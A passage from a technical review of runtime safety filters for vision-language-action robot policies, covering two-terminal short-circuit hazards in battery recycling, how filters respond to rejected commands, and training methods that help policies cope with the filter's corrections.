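*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 91.2% of episodes without a collision. Its filter covers the whole arm and the object in the gripper. However, its unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes, while Hu and colleagues measured 17.1% for π0.5 and Agarwal and Raghunathan about 16.6%, so the tests probably differ in more than the filter.

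### A hazard that takes two terminals

All these filters keep the arm away from individual objects. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, study a hazard that does not fit this pattern. A metal object can short-circuit a charged battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but being near one terminal is harmless. If d₁ and d₂ are the object's distances from the terminals, the dangerous states are those in which

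max(d₁, d₂) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the margin. A conventional filter would keep the object away from each terminal separately, so it would block every state in which min(d₁, d₂) ≤ ρ. This also rules out many harmless motions.

Cao and colleagues simulated an OpenVLA policy carrying groceries past a battery module. They counted a hazard whenever an object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals, which happened in 26.9% of episodes without a filter. The exact rule, which restricts only objects near both terminals, had no real advantage over the conventional rule, which restricts objects near either one, once each had a suitable margin. With margins of 20 millimetres for the exact rule and 10 for the conventional rule, both reduced the hazard rate to 1.6%, with task success of 42.7% and 44.3% respectively. An object that approaches both terminals nearly always gets close to one of them first,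 so the conventional rule catches the same episodes.

The choice of what to do after rejecting a command made a much bigger difference. These are the results for the exact rule, over 192 episodes each:

| Response to a rejected command | Task success | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Stand still | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Smallest correction that passes | 46.9% | 14.1% |
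| First passing action from a fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% |

Standing still fails because the policy keeps outputting nearly the same command and the filter keeps rejecting it. The smallest correction leaves the object at the edge of the forbidden region, where it may repeatedly cross into the hazard. Closeness is itself the hazard here, whereas it is harmless for a filter that only has to prevent contact. A wider margin would probably make the smallest correction work better, but Cao and colleagues compared these responses at only one margin per rule.

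The study also tested errors in the geometry, using the conventional rule. Random errors of 20 millimetres in the terminals' positions raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%, and a 10-millimetre error in the size of the carried object raised it to 12.0%. The position errors are independent and can partly offset each other, whereas an object that is bigger than assumed is closer to both terminals than the filter calculates. A monitor that reacts only to contact did not reduce the hazard rate, because two thirds of the hazards in that test involved no contact. The whole study took place in simulation, without an electrical model.

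### Where corrections take the policy

A filter can prevent a collision but cause the task to fail. With stationary hazards, the share of episodes that avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with all five ellipsoids guarded. Hu and colleagues observed such failures when AEGIS lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the policy's training data. From there, the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never got back to the goal.

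Action chunks add to the problem. Agarwal and Raghunathan's policy outputs ten commands at a time, enough for half a second, and receives no information about the filter's corrections until the next chunk. The commands are relative motions, so if the filter pushes the gripper 3 centimetres to the side early in a chunk, the remaining commands still lower it, but beside the cup.

A filtered robot may need a better policy than an unfiltered one. Agarwal and Raghunathan sped up their policy by shortening the computation that generates its actions. This did not significantly change the success rate without the filter, but with the filter, success fell by about four percentage points in the 300-millimetre condition.

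Braking along the planned path, as Römer and colleagues do, avoids this problem but cannot move the arm around a stationary obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the barrier constraint and adds an objective term that favours safe actions leading around the obstacle and back to the task. This approach resembles the planner described earlier, which sits above the filter, and it addresses stalls more directly than it addresses unfamiliar states.

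Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, change the training data instead. Their method, InteR-VLA, adds demonstrations that complete the task along different paths, so that the policy has training data for more of the places where a filter might push it. A short calculation motivates this. Let p_nom be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, p_div the distribution in the additional, more varied ones, and p_filt the distribution that the robot encounters with the filter on. Measure the distance between two distributions by

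TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds,

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. If a fraction β of the data is varied, the triangle inequality gives

TV(p_mix, p_filt) ≤ (1 − β) · TV(p_nom, p_filt) + β · TV(p_div, p_filt).

If the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered states than the ordinary ones are, a mixture of the two is also closer than the ordinary ones alone. For example, if the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 1.8, the varied ones are at 1.2, and three quarters of the data is varied, the mixture's distance is at most 1.35.

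The result is correct, but its key assumption is that the varied demonstrations are closer, which Huang and colleagues do not measure. They also treat p_filt as fixed, although a retrained policy moves differently and encounters different states. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

These used a real arm, two tasks (putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer) and two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial. All policies trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one type:

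- ordinary demonstrations, with obstacles present but not in the way
- diverse demonstrations, with curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, and no obstacles
- avoidance demonstrations, in which the operator steers over an obstacle or past it on either side

The filter followed the AEGIS design. Safe success over 20 trials each was:

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Diverse, filter | Avoidance, filter |
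|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The paper's headline result, an increase from 0% to as much as 90%, combines the effects of the filter and the data. The fairer baseline is the filter with ordinary demonstrations, at 5% to 40%. The gain over that baseline is still large, and with π0.5 it is far too large to be due to chance. Twenty trials are too few to tell whether avoidance demonstrations are better than diverse ones.

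The arm did not collide in any of these 240 physical trials with the filter on, although AEGIS collided in about 30% of the simulated episodes. The physical scenes were probably easier, with one obstacle directly in the gripper's path, and a simulator can register a 1-millimetre shift that an observer would miss.

Other tests also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. With the number of demonstrations held constant, policies completed the sponge task safely more often when operators had shown more ways around the obstacle. Variety in one task also helped in the other. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary demonstrations with the drawer, a policy closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% after training on ordinary data alone.

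The π0.5 policy trained on diverse demonstrations may do better partly because it needs fewer corrections from the filter, rather than because it copes better with them. Without the filter, it avoided the obstacle in 80% of sponge trials, while the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations always collided. Counting the corrections per trial would help to separate the two effects. In practice, the distinction matters mainly when an obstacle appears where no demonstration went around it.

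Policies can also train on the filter's corrections directly. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains by reinforcement learning with the same filter it will be deployed with, so it learns from the consequences of each correction to avoid unnecessary ones. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses recorded demonstrations and alternates between training the policy on the task and training it to output the corrected actions. Both approaches tie the policy to a particular filter or set of constraints, whereas collecting Huang and colleagues' diverse demonstrations requires no filter or obstacle.

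The filter was still needed with better training data. When Huang and colleagues switched it off and used unfamiliar obstacles, the policy trained on diverse demonstrations avoided collisions in only 50% of trials, and the policy trained on avoidance demonstrations did so in 35%.
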